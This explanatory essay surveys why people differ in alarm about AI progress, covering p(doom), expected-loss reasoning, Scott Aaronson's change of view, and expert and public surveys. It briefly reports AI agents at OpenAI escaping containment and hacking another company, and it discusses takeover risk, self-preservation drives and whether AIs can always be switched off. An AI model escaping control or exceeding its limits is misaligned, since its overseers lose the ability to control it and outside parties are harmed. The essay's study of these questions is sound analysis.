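# Why observers differ in alarm about the pace of AI progress

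## What does it mean to be alarmed by the pace of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly since the early 2020s, and people who follow it closely disagree about how worried to be. Some regard current systems as useful but unreliable tools whose effects society will absorb over decades. Others see the first stages of a technology that could slip out of human control, and they want governments to slow it down or stop it. Alarm here means the judgement that AI progress calls for urgent concern or action. It depends on what a person expects to happen and on how much risk they will tolerate, so two people can accept the same facts and react in opposite ways.

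GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, drew opposing reactions of this kind. It is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from vast amounts of text and writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word. IEEE Spectrum's *The AI Apocalypse*, a scorecard in the engineering magazine's August 2023 issue, collected what 22 prominent AI figures had said about such models and about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with a flexible, human-level intellect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI might surpass humans and kill everyone, took GPT-4 as a clear sign that AGI was imminent. The roboticist Rodney Brooks held that the field was no closer to AGI than it had been 30 years before. The Decoder's *22 AI experts and their opinions on LLM to AGI* counted eight of the 22 who thought language models could lead to AGI and four who thought AGI could bring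 doomsday. Spectrum's editors assigned the positions themselves, based on articles, posts and books, so the tally illustrates the spread of opinion but does not measure it.

Brooks and Yudkowsky were largely answering different questions in what they wrote that month. In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, Brooks told readers to calm down and argued that they were mistaking performance for competence. One of his examples was an exchange in which ChatGPT agreed that a smaller car might help with a table that would not fit. He based his case against imminent catastrophe on a history of overblown expectations, listing more than two dozen earlier techniques, from 1960s search algorithms to the game-playing program AlphaGo, that people had taken as heralds of human-level machines. He also wondered whether he was just matching patterns himself. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t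 Enough*, published in *TIME*, wrote that the key issue was what happens after AI becomes smarter than people, whatever it could do that spring. He thought that making such a system safe might take 30 years or more, and that a failed first attempt would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Brooks's examples could all be sound without refuting that argument, because it did not depend on GPT-4 being reliable.

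GPT-4 is long out of date. Companies now run agents, AI systems that carry out long chains of steps on a computer on their own. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, recalls that by 2025 agents could automate software tasks lasting hours. In the summer of 2026 agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and hacked another company. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes how people and AI both contributed to solving the Navier–Stokes problem that September. An OpenAI model produced a 166-page argument that a smooth fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth external force acts on it. In October OpenAI released 372 more mathematical results, and Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) counts the release among the biggest events in the history of mathematics.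 In November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*.

Yudkowsky remains alarmed, and Brooks was still calm in August 2026, before the largest of the mathematical results. Three years of such progress do not appear to have brought the two closer together, which suggests that alarm depends on more than the quality of the latest system.

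### What the word bundles together

Some of the disagreement is about the present level of AI, meaning what it can do now. Researchers often gauge this with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which allow them to compare systems with each other or with people. Observers can agree on a system's score but disagree about its level, because the score needs interpretation. When a person does well in a hard exam, others can guess fairly safely what else that person can do. Brooks complained in 2023 that observers wrongly judge software the same way.

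The rate of change is a separate matter, and how fast it seems depends largely on what someone is watching. In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks says a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, after which improvements may arrive every six months and "it feels like the ground is shaking". He says software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread at scale, and that the technologies that reshaped the economy took over 50 years of continuous deployment. He rode in a driverless Waymo taxi 39 years after first sitting through a talk on a self-driving car, and it dropped him somewhere other than his house. An observer who watches research sees much faster change than Brooks does, though both have the facts right.

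People can also agree about where AI is heading but disagree about how fast it will get there. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, combine a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Views on speed vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), expects very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. A month earlier, the economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, had put superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power", implying that it may never get any nearer.

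The pace of AI is frightening only if it leads to something dangerous, and people disagree about where the danger begins. Yudkowsky places that threshold above human ability, so he sees a system that merely rivals people as a warning and not yet the catastrophe. Noah Smith, who writes on economics, examines another view in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), in which the danger begins once AI can improve itself so fast that it becomes godlike almost at once. He doubts that the safety debate should center on this. Yet in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he reports being a lot more worried than three years earlier about AI that would kill people. He thinks a future in which benevolent machines leave humanity comfortable and mostly useless would be sad but not particularly terrifying. So a person can reject the usual story about runaway speed and still be alarmed,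 and can also expect superintelligence and find some versions of it tolerable.

Alarm also involves the chance that things go wrong, which debates about AI usually express as p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The catastrophe is most often existential, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. People often quote the number without the event or the deadline, and two figures are comparable only if both match. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn identifies a deeper problem, which is that one number blends the evidence a person has with the evidence that is missing.

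Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A fair estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one. A star is certain on only one side in six, but plausible on four in six, since only the two blanks rule it out. If all six sides were visible, these three values would be the same.

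Lohn proposes splitting an expert's view on AI into certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance, which add up to one. An expert with the values 0.25, 0.75 and 0 and another with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 would both state a probability of 25%, because a quarter of the evidence each has points to catastrophe. But the first expert considers catastrophe mostly ruled out, whereas the second has almost no evidence either way and finds catastrophe 99.7% plausible. These are very different things to tell a government. Jeff Kaufman's alarm is somewhat like the second expert's view. In *Why I'm Scared About AI*, Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2026), says that nobody should be confident of a good outcome, but does not say that a bad one is certain.

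### The same probability, two reactions

Two people who agree about all of this, including the probability of a particular event, can still differ on how much risk is acceptable.

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, and C the cost of an action that would prevent it. Someone who weighs expected costs will act when the expected loss, p × L, is greater than C, which means that their threshold for acting is a probability of C/L. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the loss at 1,000 units and the probability at 2%, so the expected loss is 20. Anna thinks slowing AI down would cost 10, so her threshold is 1%. Ben thinks it would cost 50, perhaps because he expects more from the medicines and growth that would be delayed, so his threshold is 5%. Anna should therefore act and Ben should not, even though they agree on the probability and the loss. Ben will think Anna is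 hysterical, and she will think he is reckless. Further evidence about AI will resolve their disagreement only if it moves their shared estimate below 1% or above 5%, or changes their view of the costs.

The rule assumes that the action works. If slowing down would remove only half the risk, both triggers double, to 2% and 10%. Anna, who puts the risk at 2%, would then be indifferent. A person may therefore oppose a pause because they doubt it would work, without being especially optimistic about AI. The size of the loss matters at least as much. If Ben came to count all the generations that extinction would prevent, and raised L from 1,000 to 100,000, his trigger would fall from 5% to 0.05%. Not everyone will accept a rule based on expected losses when the possible loss is human extinction. Some would give up far more than the rule justifies to avoid even a small chance of it.

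In 2023, Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs (the computing jobs that produce new models), enforced if necessary by airstrikes on rogue data centres, even at some risk of nuclear exchange. When the Effective Altruism Forum carried excerpts, one commenter replied that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, as the commenter took Yudkowsky to do, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20%. The commenter's own estimate was below 20%, yet they said they were genuinely frightened of AGI. A person can be alarmed enough to want treaties and still reject a measure that only a much higher chance of doom would justify.

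### Impressed in 2023, alarmed in 2026

Scott Aaronson's views help illustrate these distinctions because he has put them on record at several points. In 2023, while working at OpenAI on ways to make its products safer, he wrote *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, which he begins by mocking colleagues who kept announcing what AI would never do. He accepted how capable AI was and how fast it was improving, but doubted that this would lead to catastrophe.

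Aaronson's doubt centred on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any degree of intelligence can go with any goal, so that a mind far beyond Einstein's might care only about making paperclips. He granted that this was possible but denied that it was the natural outcome. He argued that learning has tended to improve people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and that a machine that had mastered moral philosophy might come to question the goal of making paperclips. He also thought it plausible that AI would remain a set of tools with no more capacity for plotting than a search bar. He acknowledged that his argument relied heavily on the analogy with people, and he described his answer as emotional.

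Aaronson's post contains two figures of about 2%. One is his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe that he would accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions, which he had earlier said might be as high as 0.02. Some readers mistook this risk tolerance for a forecast. The other figure is his forecast that the race to build generative AI had about a 2% chance of playing a central causal role in human extinction. He put the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes in the coming century much higher, and expected AI to be involved in any such event somehow.

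Aaronson gave the AI race a similar or better chance of playing a central role in *saving* humanity, which explains much of his calm. In the units used above, stopping AI would avert an expected loss of 20 but also forgo an expected gain of 20, if saving humanity is as good as extinction is bad. Any other drawback of stopping would then make continuing the better choice. He concluded that AI development should proceed "with extreme caution".

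By 2025 Aaronson had moved partway toward alarm. In his post on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he was not nearly as confident of doom as they were. He still had doubts about orthogonality, and he suspected that practical bottlenecks would hold up a machine trying to take over the world. But he had come to think that urgent action did not require such confidence, and he now wanted governments to be more cautious and citizens to press them if they refused.

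In September 2026 Aaronson went much further. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* recalls that twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists named the signs that would make them panic: AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, or AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of mathematical questions with million-dollar prizes. Both had now happened. Aaronson presented his new view as an update of the sceptics' old one, and expressed it as a scream written in a long string of capital As. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization in their lifetimes, and that he himself had been wrong. In late November he said that the past week looked and felt much as he had always imagined the start of an AI singularity, the point at which machine progress runs beyond human control or prediction; @Alvy (2026) quotes him in *Singulari-ya*.

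Some of the signs he listed bear more directly than others on his earlier reasons for calm. A proof about fluid flow is strong evidence of ability, which he did not doubt in 2023, but it tells us little about whether a very capable machine would have decent goals. The agents that escaped and hacked a company are better evidence about goals, since they were capable systems doing what their makers had tried to prevent, though this falls well short of trying to seize the world. His concession to Yudkowsky also does not amount to agreement that everyone will die. In the same post, he describes enormous uncertainty about what life will look like and treats it as still open whether we will succeed in directing AI towards human flourishing.

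## Who is alarmed, and does knowing or using AI change that?

Aaronson understood AI well both when he was calm about it and when he no longer was, so expertise alone did not determine how alarmed he was. Pollsters and researchers have asked much larger groups related questions and found that AI experts are more hopeful than the public but also expect faster progress and more serious accidents.

### Experts and the public

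In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Another 37% felt both equally, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when the share jumped from 38% to 52%. The overall share has hardly moved since, but it has changed within age groups. Among adults under 30, it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in June 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56% to 47%.

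These figures measure unease, which is broader than alarm about progress. The survey question asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel (Pew Research Center, 2026), and someone could answer "concerned" because of a bad experience with a customer service bot. Worry about jobs probably plays a large part, since 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) came closer to measuring alarm about pace by asking 5,119 adults in February whether AI was advancing too quickly. About two-thirds thought so, and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. Looking 20 years ahead, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one.

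AI experts are much more hopeful than the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of data on AI, compares 1,013 American AI experts with 5,410 members of the public, using surveys from 2024. In these surveys, 73% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. For the United States as a whole, they were 56% and 17%, according to The Next Web (2026).

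Newer figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to collect regular forecasts from the same people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of high accuracy on short-range questions. In spring 2026, it asked all three groups about AI's benefits and the pace of its progress (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026), and then about its dangers (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

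| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median year by which AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median probability, by 2050, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

Superforecasters expected the fastest progress, the most harm and the most benefit, while the public expected the slowest progress and the least harm and benefit. In the panel's data overall, Stanford HAI finds that when the public and the experts disagree about what AI will be able to do, the public expects slower progress 71% of the time. Americans are gloomier than experts even though they expect slower progress and less harm. They seem to doubt that AI's benefits will be large, or that they will share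 in them.

Fifty deaths is a low bar for such a widely used technology, and experts are also concerned about far worse outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow that large, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

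An expert can therefore expect AI to do good on balance and still think there is a one in ten chance that fast progress would lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. Under the expected-loss rule that divided Anna and Ben, a risk of that size would justify very costly precautions. Experts who say in a survey that they are "positive" about AI may therefore still be alarmed.

### Tools and agents

Experts also disagree a great deal among themselves. Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variation in their panel's forecasts to differences between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The best-known earlier survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023 with 2,778 AI researchers, found a similar spread. Roughly 40% of the researchers saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, but the survey did not examine the beliefs behind these answers.

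Severin Field looked for those beliefs in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who responded, about 10%, rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had drawn the statements from objections that researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews about AI risk. In the survey, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

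| Statement (shortened) | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
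| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

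Field describes the answers as tending to fall into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that an off switch will always work, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. They also want AGI sooner. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

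The averages by profession suggest a less tidy split. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect self-preservation drives to emerge. They differed far more on whether people could always turn off a misbehaving system and whether the risks are overstated. The dispute may therefore be more about whether people could contain a system with such drives than about whether the drives will appear. The clusters also overlap. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks overstated, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. Someone can consistently find the usual estimates too high and still want colleagues to work on the problem.

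Some respondents with low scores on runaway AI still worried about other harms from AI. One wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another worried about slow damage from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

Field suspects that many sceptics have not encountered the arguments about AI safety. Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas from the field, including scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their overseers). Of those who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the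 correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the idea would account for about 5% of the variation in that answer and explain little of the disagreement among experts.

The abstract also makes the respondents look less informed than they were. It gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little about it. So at least 37% had heard of it, and more if any of the 63% had.

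A larger problem is that the direction of cause is unclear. Ignorance of the arguments could keep people calm, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety than those who find it fanciful. In the same survey, the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with technical ideas in machine learning, so a sceptic could say that alarm comes from not knowing how the systems work. Correlations like these cannot show whether either explanation is right.

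Field also tested whether a short reading could change participants' minds, assigning each person one of four passages at random. Three were warnings: a summary of alignment worries by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; an older piece by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general; and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the reading had an effect, and the four groups reacted similarly. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews. It may also reflect a weak test, since only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, and they spent only a few minutes on an excerpt.

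The comparison between professions is based on even fewer people, probably seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry, judging by the averages in the table. If one of seven safety researchers moved from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the group's average would shift by more than half a point. Most of the safety researchers had also taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study, so they may have more in common than their profession. People already interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to reply. The survey is good evidence that these beliefs tend to occur together, but weak evidence about how common each set of beliefs is or what causes it.

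### Does a weak chatbot keep people calm?

A popular explanation is that people differ in alarm because they are judging different products. In Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026), Andrej Karpathy, who held senior AI roles at OpenAI and Tesla, complains that many people base their view of AI on a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) similarly contrasts power users, for whom AI feels like a revolution, with the average person, for whom it is closer to a smarter search bar.

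Only 3% of AI users pay for a subscription, according to an estimate cited by CNN from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, which sells such subscriptions. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told CNN that the free tier is like an eager but inexperienced intern and the paid tier is like a seasoned one.

Even people who pay for AI could find its progress hard to see. Suppose someone uses AI for recipes, letters and holiday plans, and a model already handles 98 of every 100 such requests well. A new model that can also prove theorems can improve on only two of them, so it will look much like the old one to this user. A programmer who hands over jobs that used to take all afternoon would notice the change at once. The first user is right about their own experience, but their requests have become too easy to show the difference between one generation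 of models and the next.

If familiarity with AI explained most of the difference in alarm, heavy users should be more alarmed than people who barely use it, and those who build it should be among the most alarmed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that many people who build AI or use it obsessively fear that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. It describes AI as, for many, "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". But a journalist's "many" doesn't measure how common that fear is, and there are clear counterexamples. The academics in Field's survey publish research on machine learning, so they must know more about AI than a free chatbot would show them, yet on average they leaned towards thinking catastrophic risks overstated. Brooks is another calm expert.

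A long tradition of research would predict the opposite, that people fear a technology less once they have used it. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, reviewed several such studies before surveying 1,330 American adults in May 2024. In German studies, people who knew more about AI saw fewer risks and more benefits in it. Other researchers found that familiarity was associated with greater support for autonomous vehicles and autonomous surgery, but not for autonomous weapons. In other surveys, graduate students in computing and analytics were more positive about AI than the general public. On this basis, Palm and colleagues hypothesised that people with more experience of ChatGPT would be less concerned about AI and more supportive of developing it.

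Even where people who use AI are more comfortable with it, they may have been comfortable before they started. About half of American adults never use chatbots, and when Gottfried and colleagues asked them why, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, with worries about privacy and accuracy next. People who distrust AI may avoid it. A survey taken at one moment would then show that users worry less, even if using AI had changed nobody's mind.

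In the same survey, chatbot use is a poor predictor of attitudes across groups. Adults under 30 (66%), people with high incomes (66%) and Asian Americans (70%) use chatbots at similar rates, but 48% of the young adults expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 33% of the high earners and 24% of the Asian Americans. Women are more pessimistic than men (43% against 36%) even though about as many of them use chatbots, although men are more likely to do so every day. Something other than contact with AI must explain much of the difference between groups. For young adults it may be the job market, since the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, according to Pew Research Center.

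International comparisons are mixed too. In a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries cited by Stanford HAI, more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria used AI regularly at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. China is also among the countries most excited about AI, which fits the idea that familiarity reassures people. But nervousness rose by 14 percentage points in India between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country surveyed.

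Hearing about AI appears to make people more likely to have an opinion about it, without pushing that opinion firmly in one direction. Gottfried and colleagues found that, among Americans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% expected it to have a negative effect on society and 20% a positive one. Among those who had heard a little, the figures were 41% and 13%. The share who were unsure differed most, at 8% of the first group, 16% of the second, and 50% of the small number who had heard nothing. Changes over time also suggest that there is no simple link between hearing about AI and being concerned about it. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 48% in 2026, while the share who were more concerned than excited stayed at 52%.

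These findings don't rule out the claim about free and frontier systems, because the surveys rarely separate the two. They count both someone who asks a free chatbot for a recipe once a month and someone who runs a team of agents all night as users. A good test would follow people as they move from one kind of use to the other, and ask separately how capable they think AI is and how worried they are. The two answers need not change together. Someone who discovers what an agent can do may become more impressed and more hopeful, as the superforecasters seem to be. Axios also describes a camp of "resisters", who understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want nothing to do with it. The argument about weak chatbots therefore explains why people underestimate AI more convincingly than it explains why they are calm about it.

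### How the question changes the answer

Survey results differ partly because the questions and respondents differ. Among the public members of the institute's panel, 42% expected AI's effect over 20 years to be positive, compared with 16% of Americans surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues. Their survey offered the option "equally positive and negative", which 31% chose, and asked about AI's effect on society rather than on the United States. The panel's public group also consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier research.

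The definition of the bad outcome can matter even more. The panel experts' 62% was for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people) by the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of only 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Both groups of experts could be right, because they were judging different outcomes. *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*, an announcement of the MIT findings, explains that "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

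The wording of a question can change people's answers even when the event stays the same. In a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered as odds of 1 in some number, with examples of rare events such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Many people evidently have no stable number in mind, so their answers depend on the format. Experts' answers also vary with wording. The 2,778 researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but those who were asked about the automation of every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the two dates are hard to reconcile.

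In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard raised a problem of this kind on the Effective Altruism Forum about one of the expert panel's questions. The question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Bouchard's main objection was that the slow scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI could do roughly half of all freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less had no option of their own, and Bouchard worried that the label "slow" might lead people to treat a great deal of progress as the minimum. One of the panel's authors replied that participants had to pick the *best match*, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

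The slow scenario now looks less ambitious, at least in mathematics. In that scenario, AI would rarely find novel solutions to difficult problems, but by the autumn of 2026 AI systems had found hundreds. The objection to the label did not depend on the scenario being wrong, though, because a survey can push its participants towards an answer that later turns out to be accurate.

Bouchard had also noticed a subtler problem, which the blogger titotal explained in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would choose "rapid" when looking back in 2030.

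Those can be very different numbers. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it does not, they expect 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. Their best prediction of the share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. This is because the institute scored answers by squared error, which rewards predicting the average. Had it used absolute error, the same expert should have answered 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. An expert's answer also doesn't reveal their views about AI, because someone who thinks the panel will choose at random could give the same answer as someone with firm views. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal doubts that he was the only one.

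The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, defended the design on the grounds that researchers can score a prediction about the panel even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. He also argued that the question separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from what that expert thinks colleagues will conclude, and said that other evidence supported each of the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the problem affected only one of the 18 questions, but thought it was the one most readers would care about, and suggested asking for the plain probability as well.

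The 2026 forecasts of catastrophe avoid this confusion because experts gave separate probabilities for what would happen *if* progress turns out to be slow or rapid. For the same reason, the figures of 2% and 10% are only a limited measure of how alarmed the experts are. An expert who is sure progress will be slow and one who is sure it will be rapid could give the same two answers, but the first would put the overall chance of catastrophe at 2% and the second at 10%.

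## Is AI capability one dial that turns up?

The expert panel judged the risk of catastrophe under scenarios of slow or rapid progress, each of which had AI as a whole moving at a single speed. People often picture AI's ability in a similar way, as a dial that rises from animal level to human level and beyond. This capability dial measures what AI can do, unlike the policy dial, on which society can choose only more or less technology overall. Picturing AI's ability this way can make people calm or alarmed, depending on where they think the dial now points and how far apart they think its marks are.

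### Below a cat, or about to pass Einstein

In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, called warnings of catastrophe overblown on the grounds that AI was nowhere near the level of a cat or a dog. This remark becomes an argument against alarm if capability is a single dial. On that view, a system below cat level can't do anything a cat can't do, such as carry out a cyberattack. AI would also have to pass the levels of dogs, chimpanzees and ordinary people, in that order, before it could overpower humanity. It would become able to do limited harm before it could do unlimited harm, so people could expect a small disaster to warn them of a large one.

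By 2023, language models could write computer programs, which cats can't do. Either those models were already far above cat level, or the comparison with cats was about another skill, such as finding a way around a room. That skill may well be a better measure of intelligence than programming, but a system that lacks it might still be able to attack a computer network.

Yudkowsky used the same kind of scale to reach the opposite conclusion. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, contains two drawings. One shows the everyday scale, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein. The other puts the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein near the left-hand end of a line that continues to the right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same progression in a TED talk quoted by CSER, a research centre on existential risk. In his account, AI takes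 many years to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of the village idiot, but it passes Ed Witten, a celebrated physicist, moments later. In DigitalCast's transcript, Bostrom adds that chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their fate depends more on what people do than on what chimpanzees do.

On this version of the dial, a system that seems stupid is already close to the top of the human range, so anyone waiting for it to match people will have very little time to react. How much time depends on how wide the human range is compared with the distance AI has already climbed. Suppose AI took 60 years to climb from nothing to the ability of the least able adult. At the same steady speed, it would cross the human range in one year if that range is a sixtieth as long as the climb, or in another 60 years if the two are equally long.

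Nobody has measured that distance. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that this would require a scale with equal units, like degrees Celsius, and that no measure of AI capability has them. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 in a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4. Without equal units, a dial can still rank systems, but it can't show that the human range is narrow. Some of Yudkowsky's early readers had similar doubts. In *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, an Overcoming Bias comment thread on his 2008 essay, one reader suggested that Einstein might seem further from the village idiot than the idiot is from a chimp, and another did not accept that intelligence was a single quantity.

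### The argument that AI has no IQ

*There Is No IQ for AI*, a 2023 forum post, argues against treating AI capability as a single dial. It notes that hardly anyone claims to believe in an "AI IQ", yet many people reason as if one existed. They draw charts on which AI's power rises over time, but the axis has no unit. It could represent the size of the largest models, their ability to deceive people or their effect on economic output, but none of these is quite what they mean.

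The post then argues that no test could supply the missing unit. If one could, people would not still be debating whether AI was at the level of a dog or a junior programmer. Benchmarks measure little beyond progress on the benchmark itself, and exams such as the SAT measure skills in a way that works for people. GPT-4's exam results would imply genius in a human, but it did not consistently follow simple instructions.

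Human IQ is informative because of the *general factor*, the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. A person's arithmetic skill, for example, helps predict their vocabulary. The post argues that AI has no well-replicated equivalent, citing the order in which AI gained its abilities. People once regarded chess and logic as the highest forms of thought, and then art and language, but AI mastered them without becoming generally intelligent. Image generators produced convincing photographs of people with too many fingers, and models that wrote good essays could not count the letter "i" in "inconspicuous".

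If AI abilities come in no predictable order, people cannot count on clear warnings. The post describes a common story in which AI passes recognisable milestones, a frightening but survivable incident persuades governments to act, and researchers use the remaining time, with some help from AI that is not yet superhuman, to make the technology safe. Some people use this story to argue against pausing now, because a pause would delay the incident that might persuade everyone. But if capability is not a single dial, there may be no point at which everyone agrees that AI has gone too far. The post adds that people get used to each step. A strike by Hollywood writers over AI would have sounded like science fiction five years earlier, but it seemed normal when it came. That tendency does not depend on whether AI has an IQ. Aaronson is a partial exception, because he changed his mind when the signs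 that sceptics had named appeared.

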